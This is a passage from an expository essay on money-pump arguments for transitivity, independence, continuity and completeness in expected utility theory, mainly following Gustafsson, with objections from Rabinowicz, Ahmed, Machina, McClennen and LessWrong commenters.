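The upfront design extends to longer cycles if the dean adds an offer for each further option. He can also use it to extract as much money as he likes, if one cent is never enough to reverse the scholar's preference between neighbouring options. The design grew out of a puzzle in Rabinowicz (2001), *A centipede for intransitive preferrers*, in which three free swaps would take the scholar from A to B, from B to C, and from C back to A with a small bonus. Refusing any swap ends the trading. She would refuse the last swap because she prefers C to A with the bonus. The second swap would therefore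 leave her with C, and she would refuse it because she prefers B. The first would then leave her with B, and she refuses it because she prefers A. She misses a free bonus, but nobody profits at her expense. Rabinowicz thought at the time that exploiting a cycle would require the stronger assumption about trust, but the Upfront Money Pump works without it.

Dougherty avoids backward induction. The agent starts with one unit each of A, B and C, and the dealer offers to swap an A for a C, a C for a B, and a B for an A at a small charge. She prefers to make each swap whether or not she makes the others, and making all three leaves her with what she had, minus the charge. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz point out that this works only for goods that come in units, and only if her preference for another unit doesn't depend on how many she has. It also requires that making one swap doesn't affect whether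 she makes the next.

### Intransitive preferences without a cycle

Acyclicity requires that an agent who prefers X₁ to X₂, X₂ to X₃, and so on down to Xₙ does not prefer Xₙ to X₁. Transitivity is stronger, because it also covers indifference. Suppose the scholar prefers A to B and B to C, but the extra $1,000 in contract C exactly makes up for the lower title, so she is indifferent between A and C. Her preferences are acyclic but intransitive, because Transitivity requires her to prefer A to C.

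The Upfront Money Pump does not work on her as it stands. At the third offer she could as easily keep A as take C, so at the second she does not know whether refusing B would lead to something better or worse. Gustafsson gives three ways to complete the argument.

The simplest method turns her preferences into a cycle by replacing A with A⁻, which is A minus $20. She prefers A to B by enough that she still prefers A⁻ to B. If losing $20 is enough to break the tie between A and C, she also prefers C to A⁻. She then prefers A⁻ to B, B to C, and C to A⁻, so the dean can use the upfront pump on her with A⁻ as the starting contract.

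The weak point is the claim that $20 breaks the tie. Someone might be indifferent between free trips to Austin and Boston and still be indifferent if the Boston trip cost a dollar, although she would rather go to Boston free than pay the dollar. These preferences violate Transitivity, so ruling them out would assume what the argument is meant to prove. Gustafsson replies that indifference that persists despite small losses is like a gap in her preferences, and that a money pump he designed for gaps would also work on her. The argument then depends on his case against incomplete preferences.

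Another way uses tickets that pay out a contract depending on which of three events happens, each with some chance of occurring:

| | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket 1 | A | B | C |
| Ticket 2 | B | C | A |
| Ticket 3 | C | A | B |

Ticket 1 gives the dean a prize she prefers to ticket 2's in the first two events, and an equally good one in the third. If she prefers any ticket that is at least as good in every event and better in at least one, she prefers ticket 1 to ticket 2. By the same reasoning, she prefers ticket 2 to ticket 3 and ticket 3 to ticket 1. Her strict preferences therefore form a cycle, and the argument doesn't assume that a small loss breaks a tie. The method also covers a coffee drinker who cares only about taste and prefers three lumps of sugar to one, but is indifferent between one and two and between two and three.

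The third way leaves her preferences among the contracts alone and adds an offer to the pump. Let C⁺ be contract C with a bonus small enough that she still prefers B. Accepting any of these offers ends the trading:

1. Pay $20 and keep A.
2. Swap A for B.
3. Swap A for C⁺.
4. Swap A for C.

At the fourth offer she might end up with either A or C. If she refuses the third offer, she therefore risks ending up with C, which is worse than C⁺, and cannot get anything she prefers to C⁺, so she would accept the third offer. She prefers B to C⁺, so she would accept the second offer. She prefers A⁻ to B, so she pays at the first. The argument requires that adding a bonus to C does not make it worse than A, which is easier to accept than the claim that $20 must break a tie. It also requires Completeness, to rule out a gap between A and C⁺, and assumes that a rational agent avoids a risk with no possible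 benefit. It does not cover the coffee drinker who cares only about taste, so full Transitivity still needs one of the other two methods.

### Describing the outcomes more finely

An agent's preferences can seem cyclic because we describe her options too roughly. In an example that Gustafsson discusses, a man would rather stay at home than go to Rome, and would rather go to Rome than climb mountains. But between home and the mountains, he chooses the mountains, because staying at home would then be cowardly. The cycle disappears once we treat staying at home as a coward and staying at home without being one as different options.

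A defender of cycles can try the same reply to the pump. The scholar prefers A⁻ to B, but she might prefer B to "A⁻ when I could have kept A". If so, she can refuse to pay the dean without choosing against her preferences. But this reply is always available. If any difference in circumstances can make two outcomes distinct, no series of choices can count against an agent's preferences, and Acyclicity rules out nothing.

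John Broome therefore proposed that we treat two outcomes as different if and only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. Gustafsson adjusts this rule because reason might require a gap between two very different outcomes, which should still count as different. On his version, two outcomes are the same if and only if reason requires indifference between them. The man may rationally care about cowardice, so his two ways of staying at home are different outcomes. The scholar's new description describes a different outcome only if she may rationally care, for its own sake, about whether the dean has pumped her.

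Gustafsson argues that she may not. In the dean's original series, the chance to keep A for free is gone by the time she can swap B for A⁻, and giving weight to it would be like honoring a sunk cost. This reply is less convincing for the upfront pump, because she has not yet lost anything when the dean makes his first offer. Gustafsson answers that if she refuses that offer, she can no longer be pumped, so she follows her ordinary preferences and chooses B. She can foresee this at the start, so she should already treat A as lost and compare only A⁻ with B.

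He acknowledges that this restricts what a rational agent may want, which a purely formal theory of decision would not do. The restriction is disputable, since a scholar who would rather take a slightly worse contract than hand $20 to a dean who has done nothing for it may be proud, but she is not obviously irrational. If her preference is rationally permissible, the upfront pump does not work on her. Her preferences over the more finely described outcomes need not be cyclic, so she would be a counterexample to the pump but not to Acyclicity.

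### Refusing to deal

In 1986 Frederic Schick objected that an agent who foresees the offers can turn them down. In the upfront pump, refusing all three would leave the scholar with A at no cost, but she would have to refuse C at the third offer, when she prefers C to A and nothing else depends on her choice. Whether a rational agent can stick to such a plan is a question about resolute choice, which also arises for agents without cyclic preferences.

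Arif Ahmed defends a different kind of refusal, called self-regulation. A self-regulating agent avoids, where she can, any move that might lead to a result she would not have picked from the full list of possible results. If her preferences are cyclic, she needs a special rule for picking from that list, since whichever result she considers, she prefers another. One such rule excludes an option if she prefers some alternative both to it and to everything it beats. From A, A⁻, B and C, this rule excludes only A⁻, because she prefers A to A⁻ and also to B, the only option A⁻ beats. A self-regulating scholar therefore refuses to pay the dean, and then takes B.

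Gustafsson replies that the proof for the upfront pump also applies to her. She knows that refusing will lead to B, and she prefers A⁻ to B. Ahmed answers that even if she is irrational, she has still avoided exploitation. For Gustafsson this is irrelevant, because he is arguing only about what is rational. Whether she avoids exploitation would matter to anyone predicting how much money people with cyclic preferences will lose.

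Gustafsson also describes a pump that takes money from a self-regulating agent. Suppose the scholar holds a ticket that will give her contract A, B or C with equal probability. The dean offers to leave her alone for $20. If she refuses, he will wait for the draw and then offer, for $40, to swap her contract for the one she prefers to it. She knows she would accept, provided that $40 is not enough to reverse her preferences. Refusing would leave her with an equal chance of each contract and $40 less, while paying now leaves her with the same chances and only $20 less. She would not pick either result from the full list of options, which includes keeping the ticket for free. Self-regulation therefore forbids neither choice, and she pays the $20.

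According to Rabinowicz, even an agent who cannot escape a money pump may not be irrational. He thinks we should also ask whether her preferences are well-grounded, as the shopper's preferences among the boxes of ornaments may be. He compares her to a married couple who own their things jointly and can each trade them. The wife prefers y to x and x to z, while her husband prefers z to y. If they start with x, a dealer can charge the wife to swap x for y, the husband to swap y for z, and the wife to swap z for x. The couple lose money although neither has cyclic preferences. If an agent at different times is like different members of a family, her loss may show poor coordination rather than a fault in any one decision.

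Brian Hedden has made a similar comparison with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two rational players each do worse than they could have done together. Gustafsson objects that those players want different things, whereas the scholar has the same preferences throughout and knows what she has already chosen. The objection also applies to the comparison with the husband and wife, who want different things too. The scholar's cyclic preferences are the obvious candidate to explain why she cannot coordinate with herself, since her earlier and later preferences do not conflict.

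### Endless offers

If exploitation is a sign of irrationality, a defence of expected utility needs expected-utility agents not to be exploitable. The hardest case for Gustafsson is an endless series of growing offers. The agent may stop whenever she likes, but if she never stops, she must return everything and pay a fee. She prefers more money to less, so it seems that she should accept every offer and end up with what she had at the start, minus the fee.

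Gustafsson replies that she cannot be rationally required to accept every offer. If she were, she would know at the first offer that accepting it leads to paying the fee, and refusing would be better. Accepting every offer also cannot be merely permissible, if a rational agent avoids a move that might lead, through permissible choices, to something worse than every permissible result of the alternative. Accepting the first offer might then lead to paying the fee, while refusing it would leave her with what she already has.

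This shows that following reason does not lead to her being exploited, but it does not show what she should do instead. Gustafsson tentatively suggests that she should act only on reasons she would still accept later in the series. A desire for more money gives her no reason to stop at any point, and a plan to stop at a particular sum is arbitrary, because one more offer would always be better. He concludes that she should refuse every offer and keep what she has. This is hard to accept, since she could take the first hundred offers and walk away richer without ever paying a fee.

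The three-offer pump does not raise this problem. If the scholar's preferences among the contracts were complete and transitive, backward induction would lead her to a contract at least as good as A, and she would never pay the dean to go away.

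## Choices under risk and the agent who sticks to a plan

An agent can have cyclic preferences without any risk, but violations of Independence involve lotteries. The familiar violations come from the appeal of a sure thing. Many people prefer $3,000 for certain to an 80 per cent chance of $4,000, yet also prefer a 20 per cent chance of $4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of $3,000. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described choices of this kind in 1979. Economists call the pattern the common-ratio effect, because the ratio between the chances of winning is 5 to 4 in both pairs.

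Expected utility theory allows someone to prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80 per cent chance of $4,000, or to prefer a 20 per cent chance of $4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of $3,000, but not both. The first preference can be sensible for someone who gains much more from the first $3,000 than from another $1,000. The second pair of options is the first pair with each option mixed with a 3/4 chance of nothing. This reduces the certain $3,000 to a 25 per cent chance of $3,000, and the 80 per cent chance of $4,000 to a 20 per cent chance. Independence requires that mixing both options with the same thing in the same proportion leave the preference between them unchanged, so holding both preferences violates it.

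The two preferences also place contradictory requirements on utility. If u($0) = 0, the first preference requires u($3,000) > 0.8·u($4,000). The second requires 0.2·u($4,000) > 0.25·u($3,000), and multiplying both sides by 4 gives 0.8·u($4,000) > u($3,000).

### Paying to swap and swap back

Suppose a lottery has two stages. With probability 3/4 it ends at the first stage and pays nothing. If it continues, the "3,000 ticket" pays $3,000 and the "4,000 ticket" gives its holder an 80 per cent chance of $4,000. The agent holds the 3,000 ticket, and a dealer makes her two offers:

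1. Before the first stage, she can pay $5 to swap it for the 4,000 ticket. This gives her a 20 per cent chance of $4,000 instead of a 25 per cent chance of $3,000, so she pays.
2. If the lottery continues, she can pay another $5 to swap back. She is now choosing between $3,000 for certain and an 80 per cent chance of $4,000, so she pays again.

If the lottery ends early, she has lost $5. If it continues, she has $2,990 instead of $3,000. She would have done better in either case by refusing both offers.

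Stuart Armstrong's *Money pumping* (2009) calls this a weak money pump. Unlike the dean, who can repeat his cycle at once, the dealer needs a new lottery before he can charge her again, because the first draw has taken place before the second swap. Armstrong proves that, among agents whose preferences are otherwise orderly, exactly those who violate Independence can be weakly pumped. But his proof treats each offer separately, and he adds that an agent who sees the pump coming can adjust her choices to avoid it.

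She can do so here because she knows that if she buys the 4,000 ticket, she will later pay to give it up. Accepting the first offer would therefore leave her with the 3,000 ticket minus one or two fees, while refusing leaves her with the same ticket and no fees, so she refuses.

### A pump that works despite foresight

Gustafsson describes a different pump, adapted from Hammond, that works on an agent who looks ahead. Applied to the same lottery, it starts with the agent holding the 4,000 ticket. Before the first stage, the dealer offers not to propose any trade later if she pays him $5. If she refuses and the lottery continues, he will offer to swap her ticket for $3,000 without a fee.

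She knows that she would take the $3,000, so refusing the first offer amounts to choosing a 25 per cent chance of $3,000. She prefers a 20 per cent chance of $4,000, even after a $5 fee, so she pays the fee to keep her ticket and protect herself against her own later choice. She could have kept the ticket for free by refusing both offers, so she ends up $5 poorer than if she had done so, however the lottery turns out.

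The argument relies on backward induction, decision-tree separability and Gustafsson's two general premises about exploitation and irrationality. It also assumes that an agent who prefers one option to another still prefers it when it comes with some small fee. Paying the dealer ends the trading, so, as with the Upfront Money Pump, the agent need not trust herself to choose well after a mistake.

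The argument so far covers only agents whose preference reverses. But an agent who prefers X to Y also violates Independence if she is indifferent between the mixtures containing them. Gustafsson (2020), in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory*, uses an artificial example to show that ruling out reversals does not rule out this second kind of violation. Outcomes are good, neutral or cancelling, and a prospect's value is its probability of a good outcome minus its probability of a cancelling one, or zero if that difference is negative. A certain good outcome is better than a certain neutral one, but either is worth zero when mixed half and half with a cancelling outcome. Preferences based on this value never reverse and satisfy the other three axioms, but they do not maximize expected utility.

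Gustafsson handles such cases by turning the indifference into a reversal. Suppose the agent prefers X to Y but is indifferent between the two mixtures. If X becomes slightly worse, but she still prefers it to Y, the mixture containing X also becomes worse, so by Transitivity she prefers the mixture containing Y. Her preference between the mixtures is now the reverse of her preference between X and Y, so the pump applies. This step requires Transitivity, Completeness to rule out the mixtures being incomparable, and the assumption that worsening one possible outcome makes the whole mixture worse.

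The 2020 paper also gives an argument that doesn't involve a dealer. The agent enters the two-stage lottery and, if the lottery continues, chooses between $3,000 and an 80 per cent chance of $4,000. At the start she prefers the plan to gamble, but at the second stage she prefers to take the $3,000. So whichever plan she would follow, at some point she prefers another plan that is still available. Gustafsson assumes that a rational agent never follows a plan in those circumstances, and infers that her preferences are irrational. The argument needs few premises, but this premise already counts as irrational anyone who carries out a plan after ceasing to prefer it.

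### The Allais lotteries

The French economist Maurice Allais described a better-known conflict with expected utility in 1953. It involves four lotteries, shown here with the probability of each prize at the top of its column:

| | 1% | 10% | 89% |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| L2 | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| L3 | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| L4 | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

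Many people prefer L1 to L2 and L4 to L3. Yet L1 differs from L2 exactly as L3 differs from L4, since the last column is the same within each pair.

The previous pump works only if the agent prefers one of the parts that differ, $1 million for certain and a 10/11 chance of $5 million, to the other. She might be indifferent between them and still have Allais's preferences. Gustafsson therefore adapts another pump from the decision theorist Howard Raiffa. The agent holds a ticket that gives her L3 if a fair coin lands heads and L2 if it lands tails. The dealer offers to leave her alone for $10. If she refuses, he will wait for the toss and then charge her $20 to swap L3 for L4, or L2 for L1.

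She would accept either swap, so if she refuses the first offer, she will end up with L4 on heads and L1 on tails, less $20. Before the toss, that gives her a 5 per cent chance of $5 million, a 50 per cent chance of $1 million and a 45 per cent chance of nothing, exactly the same chances as the ticket she already holds. Swapping would cost her $20 without changing her chances, so she pays $10 to prevent it, although she could have kept the ticket for free.

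This pump works only if she prefers a lottery to the same lottery with a larger fee taken from every prize. Even someone who dislikes risk can easily accept this. Gustafsson notes that Lara Buchak, a philosopher who defends Allais's preferences, accepts a stronger principle.

The same design applies to Daniel Ellsberg's puzzle about unknown probabilities. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, but prefer a bet on "black or yellow" to one on "red or yellow". Suppose such a person will hold the bet on "red or yellow" if a coin lands heads and the bet on black if it lands tails. She has an even chance of winning whatever the colour of the ball. If she pays a fee after the coin lands to swap for the bet she prefers, she will still have an even chance whatever the colour, but will have lost the fee.

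### Continuity and very small risks

Gustafsson illustrates violations of Continuity with someone who prefers two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but who would not accept any chance of death to get the second bar. Suppose she faces a gamble that will almost certainly give her two bars and otherwise kill her. She prefers two bars to one by some margin, so she would still prefer two bars to one if the two cost her five cents. She also prefers one bar to any gamble that might kill her. By Transitivity, she will pay five cents to replace the gamble with two bars for certain.

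The fee stays at five cents no matter how small the risk becomes. A dealer could charge her that much to remove a one-in-a-trillion chance of death, and she would almost always have received the same thing without paying.

This is not quite exploitation, because she has bought something. Without the dealer she might have died. Gustafsson therefore needs a new premise, that it is irrational to pay a fixed amount for an outcome when walking away would bring the same outcome for free with a probability as close to 1 as one likes. He concedes that this premise may be less plausible than the one about paying for what one could have kept.

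Any other series of offers used to argue for Continuity would also need such a premise. An agent could rank prospects by their chance of the worst outcome, using the chances of better outcomes only to break ties. Gustafsson points out that this ranking satisfies the other three axioms, violates Continuity and cannot lead to a sure loss.

Continuity can also fail in the opposite direction, when an agent will give up a sure good for any chance, however small, of something far better. She might defend paying a fixed sum for a one-in-a-trillion chance of the prize by saying that it is infinitely better than what she has. Gustafsson replies that she should then pay any finite amount for the slightest increase in her chances, which seems fanatical. But he allows that an infinite difference in value may justify such behaviour, so his argument is convincing only for agents whose preferences contain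 no infinite differences. The disagreement may rarely matter in practice, because an agent who gives death an enormous but finite disutility obeys Continuity and would refuse the same gambles as the candy eater unless the risks were extremely small.

### Four kinds of chooser

The main way to escape the Independence pumps is to choose differently over time. Writers on sequential choice distinguish four approaches:

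- A **myopic** chooser treats each choice as if it were her last.
- A **naive** chooser picks the best plan now available and takes its first step, without asking whether she will carry out the rest.
- A **sophisticated** chooser predicts what she will later do and picks the best option given those predictions.
- A **resolute** chooser picks the best plan at the start and carries it out, even where she would now prefer to depart from it.

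The table gives the results for agents who all have the common-ratio preferences.

| Chooser | Starts with the 3,000 ticket; two swaps at $5 each | Starts with the 4,000 ticket; $5 to be left alone, or a later offer of $3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic | Pays for each swap offered | Pays nothing; takes the $3,000 if offered it |
| Naive | Pays for each swap offered | Pays nothing; takes the $3,000 if offered it |
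| Sophisticated | Refuses, and keeps the 3,000 ticket | Pays $5 to keep the 4,000 ticket |
| Resolute | Pays $5 for the 4,000 ticket and keeps it | Keeps the 4,000 ticket for free |

The naive chooser plans to hold the 4,000 ticket in both cases and abandons the plan at the second stage. Rabinowicz's *Wise Choice on Dynamic Decision-Making Without Independence* discusses this kind of dynamic inconsistency, in which an agent starts on a plan that she will not follow through. Foresight makes the sophisticated chooser consistent, but she still pays for her own ticket in the second case. The LessWrong post *On The Independence Axiom* at first claimed that both sophisticated and resolute choosers are immune to money pumps. Its author accepted a correction from the philosopher Elliott Thornley, who pointed out that a sophisticated chooser can pay for something she could have kept.

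Only the resolute chooser avoids exploitation in both cases. She pays $5 in the first case, but she gets a ticket she prefers and keeps it.

### Hammond's trees and Machina's objection

The economist Peter Hammond, in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (1988), derived Independence without money pumps. He started from the idea that only the consequences of behaviour should matter, and applied it to decision trees, which are diagrams of choices and chance events in the order in which they occur. His argument needs two conditions:

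1. At any point in a tree, the agent behaves as she would if the tree began there.
2. If two trees make the same prospects available, she ends up with the same prospect in both, however the trees arrange the choices.

Suppose an agent would choose X over Y if offered only those two. In one decision tree, a chance event comes first. With probability p she then chooses between X and Y, and otherwise she gets Z. By the first condition she also chooses X in this tree, which gives her the prospect pX + (1−p)Z. In a second tree she chooses at the outset between pX + (1−p)Z and pY + (1−p)Z. Both trees make the same prospects available, so by the second condition she chooses pX + (1−p)Z here too. Her choice between X and Y therefore determines her choice between the mixtures, as Independence requires.

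The conditions also give her a complete and transitive ranking, since she has to do something in every tree. They do not give her Continuity, which Hammond assumes separately in *Consequentialism, Non-Archimedean Probabilities, and Lexicographic Expected Utility*. In *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (2022), he proves that preferences are what he calls prerational if and only if they are complete and transitive, satisfy Independence and obey a related principle for uncertain events whose probabilities are not given.

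An agent with the common-ratio pattern must violate at least one of Hammond's two conditions. The sophisticated chooser violates the second, because she ends up with a 25 per cent chance of $3,000 when the draw comes first but a 20 per cent chance of $4,000 when she has to choose before it. The resolute chooser ends up with the 20 per cent chance of $4,000 in both trees, so she satisfies the second condition and violates the first.

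The first condition incorporates decision-tree separability. In Gustafsson's formulation, whether an option is rational at a choice point does not depend on parts of the tree that the agent can no longer reach. *On The Independence Axiom* concludes from Hammond's result that an agent can avoid exploitation by obeying Independence, or by giving up separability and carrying out its plans. Etchart-Vincent (2002), in *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework*, similarly argues that agents who violate Independence can be consistent over time if we drop some implicit assumptions.

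The economist Mark Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, objected to separability because risks an agent has already borne can matter to what she chooses next. His example is a mother with one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either outright. The coin lands in Abigail's favour. If the mother ignored that result, she would prefer to toss again. Instead she gives Abigail the treat, and nobody thinks her unreasonable.

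The same reasoning can remove the common-ratio reversal. When the lottery reaches its second stage, the agent has already faced a 75 per cent risk of getting nothing. If she still counts that risk, she compares a 25 per cent chance of $3,000 with a 20 per cent chance of $4,000, as she did at the start, and keeps the $4,000 ticket. She still prefers the plan, so she does not have to force herself to follow it.

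Gustafsson answers that the mother cares about fairness. "Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss" and "Abigail gets the treat because her mother picked her" are different outcomes, so she need not care about the unreachable branch for its own sake. Described this way, she does not violate Independence either. Thornley treats Allais's lotteries the same way in the comments on *On The Independence Axiom*. Winning nothing after giving up a certain million may bring a special disappointment, and someone who wants to avoid it can have Allais's preferences without violating the axiom.

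The post's author objects that this reply is always available, like the scholar's finer descriptions of her contracts. Another commenter suggests a test in which the prizes go to a charity and the chooser never learns the result. Anyone who still has Allais's preferences in that test can't be avoiding disappointment. Machina's objection applies to money only if the past risk itself matters, which is harder to accept than the mother's concern for fairness.

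### The case against resoluteness

The philosopher Edward McClennen developed the theory of resolute choice, most fully in his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*. In the second pump, a resolute agent refuses to pay the $5. If the lottery continues, the dealer offers her $3,000. She would accept if she had made no earlier choices, but she refuses because she planned to keep the ticket.

Gustafsson asks what could make this refusal rational. If the agent still prefers the $3,000, she is choosing against her own preference. Her preferences already cover everything she cares about, so she has no further reason to refuse. David Gauthier argued that she should follow the plan because doing so is better than what she would have had if she had never adopted it. Gustafsson replies that this was a good reason to adopt the plan, but that it no longer applies at the second stage, because her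 alternative is now to take $3,000, which she prefers to keeping the ticket.

Perhaps adopting the plan changes the agent's preferences, so that she no longer wants the money. In that case she escapes the pump by giving up the preferences it exploits, which hardly shows that those preferences were rational. Or perhaps adopting the plan makes her unable to depart from it, as Odysseus was unable to steer towards the Sirens once his crew had tied him to the mast. But Odysseus had the extra option of being tied up. If the agent can bind herself or change her preferences at will, the decision tree should include this as a separate choice. The dealer can then find a situation where the drawbacks of that choice outweigh its benefits, and the original pump works on her again.

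She might instead care about keeping to her plans for its own sake. Gustafsson thinks it is irrational to give weight to having adopted a plan once the reasons for adopting it are gone. He places the same restriction on what an agent may want when he argues against the scholar who does not want to be pumped. The restriction is open to the same doubt here, since many people do value keeping their resolutions.

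A milder version of resoluteness has an agent follow her plan unless she prefers to depart from it. This does not help here because she prefers the $3,000, but it matters more for agents with preferential gaps.

Defenders of resolute choice can deny that what counts is the agent's preference between the options now in front of her. She may have a stable preference about whole courses of action. *On The Independence Axiom* uses an example from ergodicity economics, a research programme associated with Ole Peters that judges gambles by how fast they would make wealth grow over time. An agent who wants the fastest growth over her whole life has the same aim at every choice, so according to the post she neither acts against her preferences nor revises them.

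The example is not decisive because, as one commenter pointed out, expected-utility agents also carry out their plans. The author needs a case in which the agent keeps to the plan even though a fresh evaluation would recommend departing from it. Another commenter argued that when each gamble multiplies wealth, the fastest growth comes from maximizing the expected logarithm of wealth, which obeys Independence. The author agreed about that case but said that the two aims differ when gambles add to wealth instead. The common-ratio lottery is a clearer test because the resolute agent turns down an option she would otherwise prefer.

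### Memory and fixed policies

Separability allows an agent to remember the whole decision tree. It denies only that her memories of closed-off branches can give her a reason to choose one option over another. The common complaint that separability describes an agent with no memory is therefore not strictly correct. People who make this complaint argue that an agent who remembers the whole tree could simply choose the best plan and execute it.

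A resolute agent has to remember how she reached a choice, because she may choose differently between the same options depending on how she got there. If someone offers her a choice between $3,000 and an 80 per cent chance of $4,000, she takes the $3,000. If she reaches the same choice through the two-stage lottery, she keeps the 80 per cent chance of $4,000.

She could also decide everything in advance and have someone else carry out the plan. An investor, for example, might instruct a broker to hold the 4,000 ticket whatever anyone offers for it. Gustafsson's reply about Odysseus applies to her, because hiring the broker is an extra option that she may not have or be able to afford. The reply is weaker against an agent that follows a fixed policy from the start, because that agent chooses only once, between policies, and makes no decision at the second choice point in Gustafsson's tree.

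Researchers on updateless decision theory treat this as the normal way to choose. An updateless agent evaluates its whole policy at once, including what it would do in situations that turn out not to arise. In a 2022 comment quoted in *On The Independence Axiom*, Scott Garrabrant wrote that every argument for utility he knows of assumes that an agent who observes something stops caring about the possibilities in which she would have observed something else. He concludes that expected utility maximization is a mistake. It is safer to conclude only that the arguments for Independence do not apply to agents who keep caring about those possibilities.

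A resolute agent has difficulty settling where her plan begins. The lottery's first stage was surely not the first risk she ever faced. If she counts every risk since birth, she has reached almost any choice through a series of unlikely events, and even "$3,000 for certain" becomes a small chance of $3,000. She might then always take the $4,000 ticket, and the common-ratio pattern would disappear. If she counts only recent risks, she needs a reason for starting there. A sophisticated chooser avoids this problem because she considers only what lies ahead.

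Another commenter on the post defends separability on the same grounds that make money pumps seem bad, arguing that an agent who ignores it passes up a gain by picking something she likes less than another option available at that moment. This is true of the resolute agent when she turns down the $3,000. But an agent who would always accept it has only a 25 per cent chance of $3,000 at the start, and both kinds of agent rank that below a 20 per cent chance of $4,000. The sophisticated chooser avoids this less-preferred gamble only by paying $5, which leaves her worse off than the resolute agent whether the lottery ends early or she goes on to win or lose.

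The resolute agent therefore avoids the loss, though her preferences still violate Independence. Refusing the $3,000 does not cost her anything that a better plan would have saved, so to show that she is irrational, a critic has to argue that the refusal is a mistake in itself.

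## Incomplete preferences

When the resolute agent turns down the $3,000, she acts against a preference she still has. An agent with preferential gaps can sometimes keep to a plan without acting against a preference, because she prefers neither of two options with a gap between them. The case for requiring complete preferences depends largely on whether she may let her plan decide between such options.

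The philosopher Elliott Thornley illustrates a gap in preferences with a woman who has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it. But she may still have no preference between the album and the egg with a dollar. No single utility function can then describe her. If lacking a preference meant assigning equal utility, the album would have the same utility as both the egg and the egg with a dollar, yet she prefers the egg with a dollar to the egg alone.

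Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, quotes the economist Robert Aumann, who in 1962 called Completeness "perhaps the most questionable" axiom of utility theory. Aumann thought it inaccurate as a description of real life and hard to accept even as a standard of rationality. In reply to one version of this worry, Gustafsson argues that a person with complete preferences need not store a ranking of every pair of options, just as a calculator doesn't store the sum of every pair of numbers. She only needs a way to rank two options when she compares them.

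Completeness is one of the four axioms, and Gustafsson also uses it as a premise in his arguments for the other three. Without it, he can still give a money-pump argument for Strong Acyclicity, a condition weaker than Transitivity that forbids any cycle of weak preferences containing a strict preference.

### A loss the agent may take or avoid

Suppose the woman owns the egg, and a dealer tells her in advance that he will make up to two offers:

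1. She can swap the egg for the album.
2. If she does, she can then pay $1 to swap the album back for the egg.

This is the Single-Souring Money Pump. She has a gap between the egg and the album, and another between the album and the egg minus a dollar, so she can accept either offer without going against her preferences. If she accepts both, she has paid a dollar for the egg she started with. But she doesn't have to accept either. She could keep the egg, or take the album and stop there. Gustafsson calls such a pump non-forcing and considers it a poor scheme for the dealer, who may end up with an egg in place of an album.

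Gustafsson nevertheless thinks that accepting both offers is irrational, and he locates the mistake in the first acceptance. His argument combines four principles:

- **The Irrationality of Single Sourings.** It is irrational to give up an option and then choose a soured version of it, if one knew the whole series of choices in advance.
- **Rational Decomposition.** If an agent with rational beliefs and preferences makes an irrational sequence of choices, at least one of those choices is irrational.
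- **Decision-tree separability.** At the second offer she can no longer get the egg for free, so this lost chance cannot make it irrational to pay for the egg.
- **Future-Choice Independence.** Whether a choice is rational doesn't depend on what the agent will in fact choose later.

The first two principles imply that one of her acceptances is irrational. Separability implies that it is not the second, so it must be the first. Future-Choice Independence implies that the first is irrational even if she would go on to keep the album, so she should keep the egg. Under the resulting rule, which Gustafsson calls Minimal Unidimensional Precaution, an agent should not give up an option for a later choice between a soured version of it and something she does not prefer to the original.

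Oddly, Precaution forbids the first swap even when an agent knows how she breaks ties and is certain that she would keep the album, so that the swap would do her no harm. Gustafsson answers that his argument assumes nothing about her beliefs. To block the argument, one would have to hold that it would be irrational for her to depart from her tie-breaking habit at the second offer, which contradicts separability. The reply is valid, but it relies on separability, without which there would be little reason to forbid a harmless swap.

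Precaution also doesn't remove every risk. In the Dual-Souring Money Pump, the woman first chooses between two menus. One offers the album, or the egg minus a dollar, and the other offers the egg, or the album minus a dollar. Whichever menu she chooses, she could end up with an item minus a dollar that the other menu offered without the deduction, and Precaution doesn't favour either menu. But she could again avoid this loss by picking the item without the deduction from the menu she chose.

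### The Precaution Money Pump

Gustafsson's next pump uses Precaution to force a loss. The woman again owns the egg. The dealer describes four offers in advance, and the trading stops as soon as she accepts one:

1. Pay $1 and keep the egg.
2. Pay $2 and keep the egg.
3. Swap the egg for the album.
4. Pay $1 and swap the egg for the album.

If she refuses all four, she keeps the egg for free. The pump assumes that her gap survives these small sums, so that she prefers neither the album to the egg minus $2 nor the egg to the album minus $1, and the reverse. Using backward induction, she reasons as follows:

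- **Fourth offer.** She has a gap between the egg and the album minus $1, so she might choose either.
- **Third offer.** Refusing could leave her with the album minus $1, and could not lead to anything she prefers to the album. By Precaution, she accepts.
- **Second offer.** Refusing would therefore lead to the album. She has a gap between the album and the egg minus $2, so she might choose either.
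- **First offer.** Refusing could leave her with the egg minus $2, and could not lead to anything she prefers to the egg minus $1. By Precaution, she pays.

She has paid a dollar for an egg she could have kept for free. If her preferential gap persists with larger sums, the dealer can add trades to the start of the series and charge her more.

The argument requires the gap to remain when either option is made slightly worse. Gustafsson's definition of a gap covers this for one option, and he adds a principle called Symmetry of Souring Sensitivity to cover the other. He reasons that a gap reflects some perplexity about how the two options compare, and that if this perplexity remains when the egg is made slightly worse, it should also remain when the album is. He also uses his two general premises about exploitation and irrationality, the Principle of Unexploitability and the Principle of Preferential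 Invulnerability. The argument also requires that the series of offers be possible.

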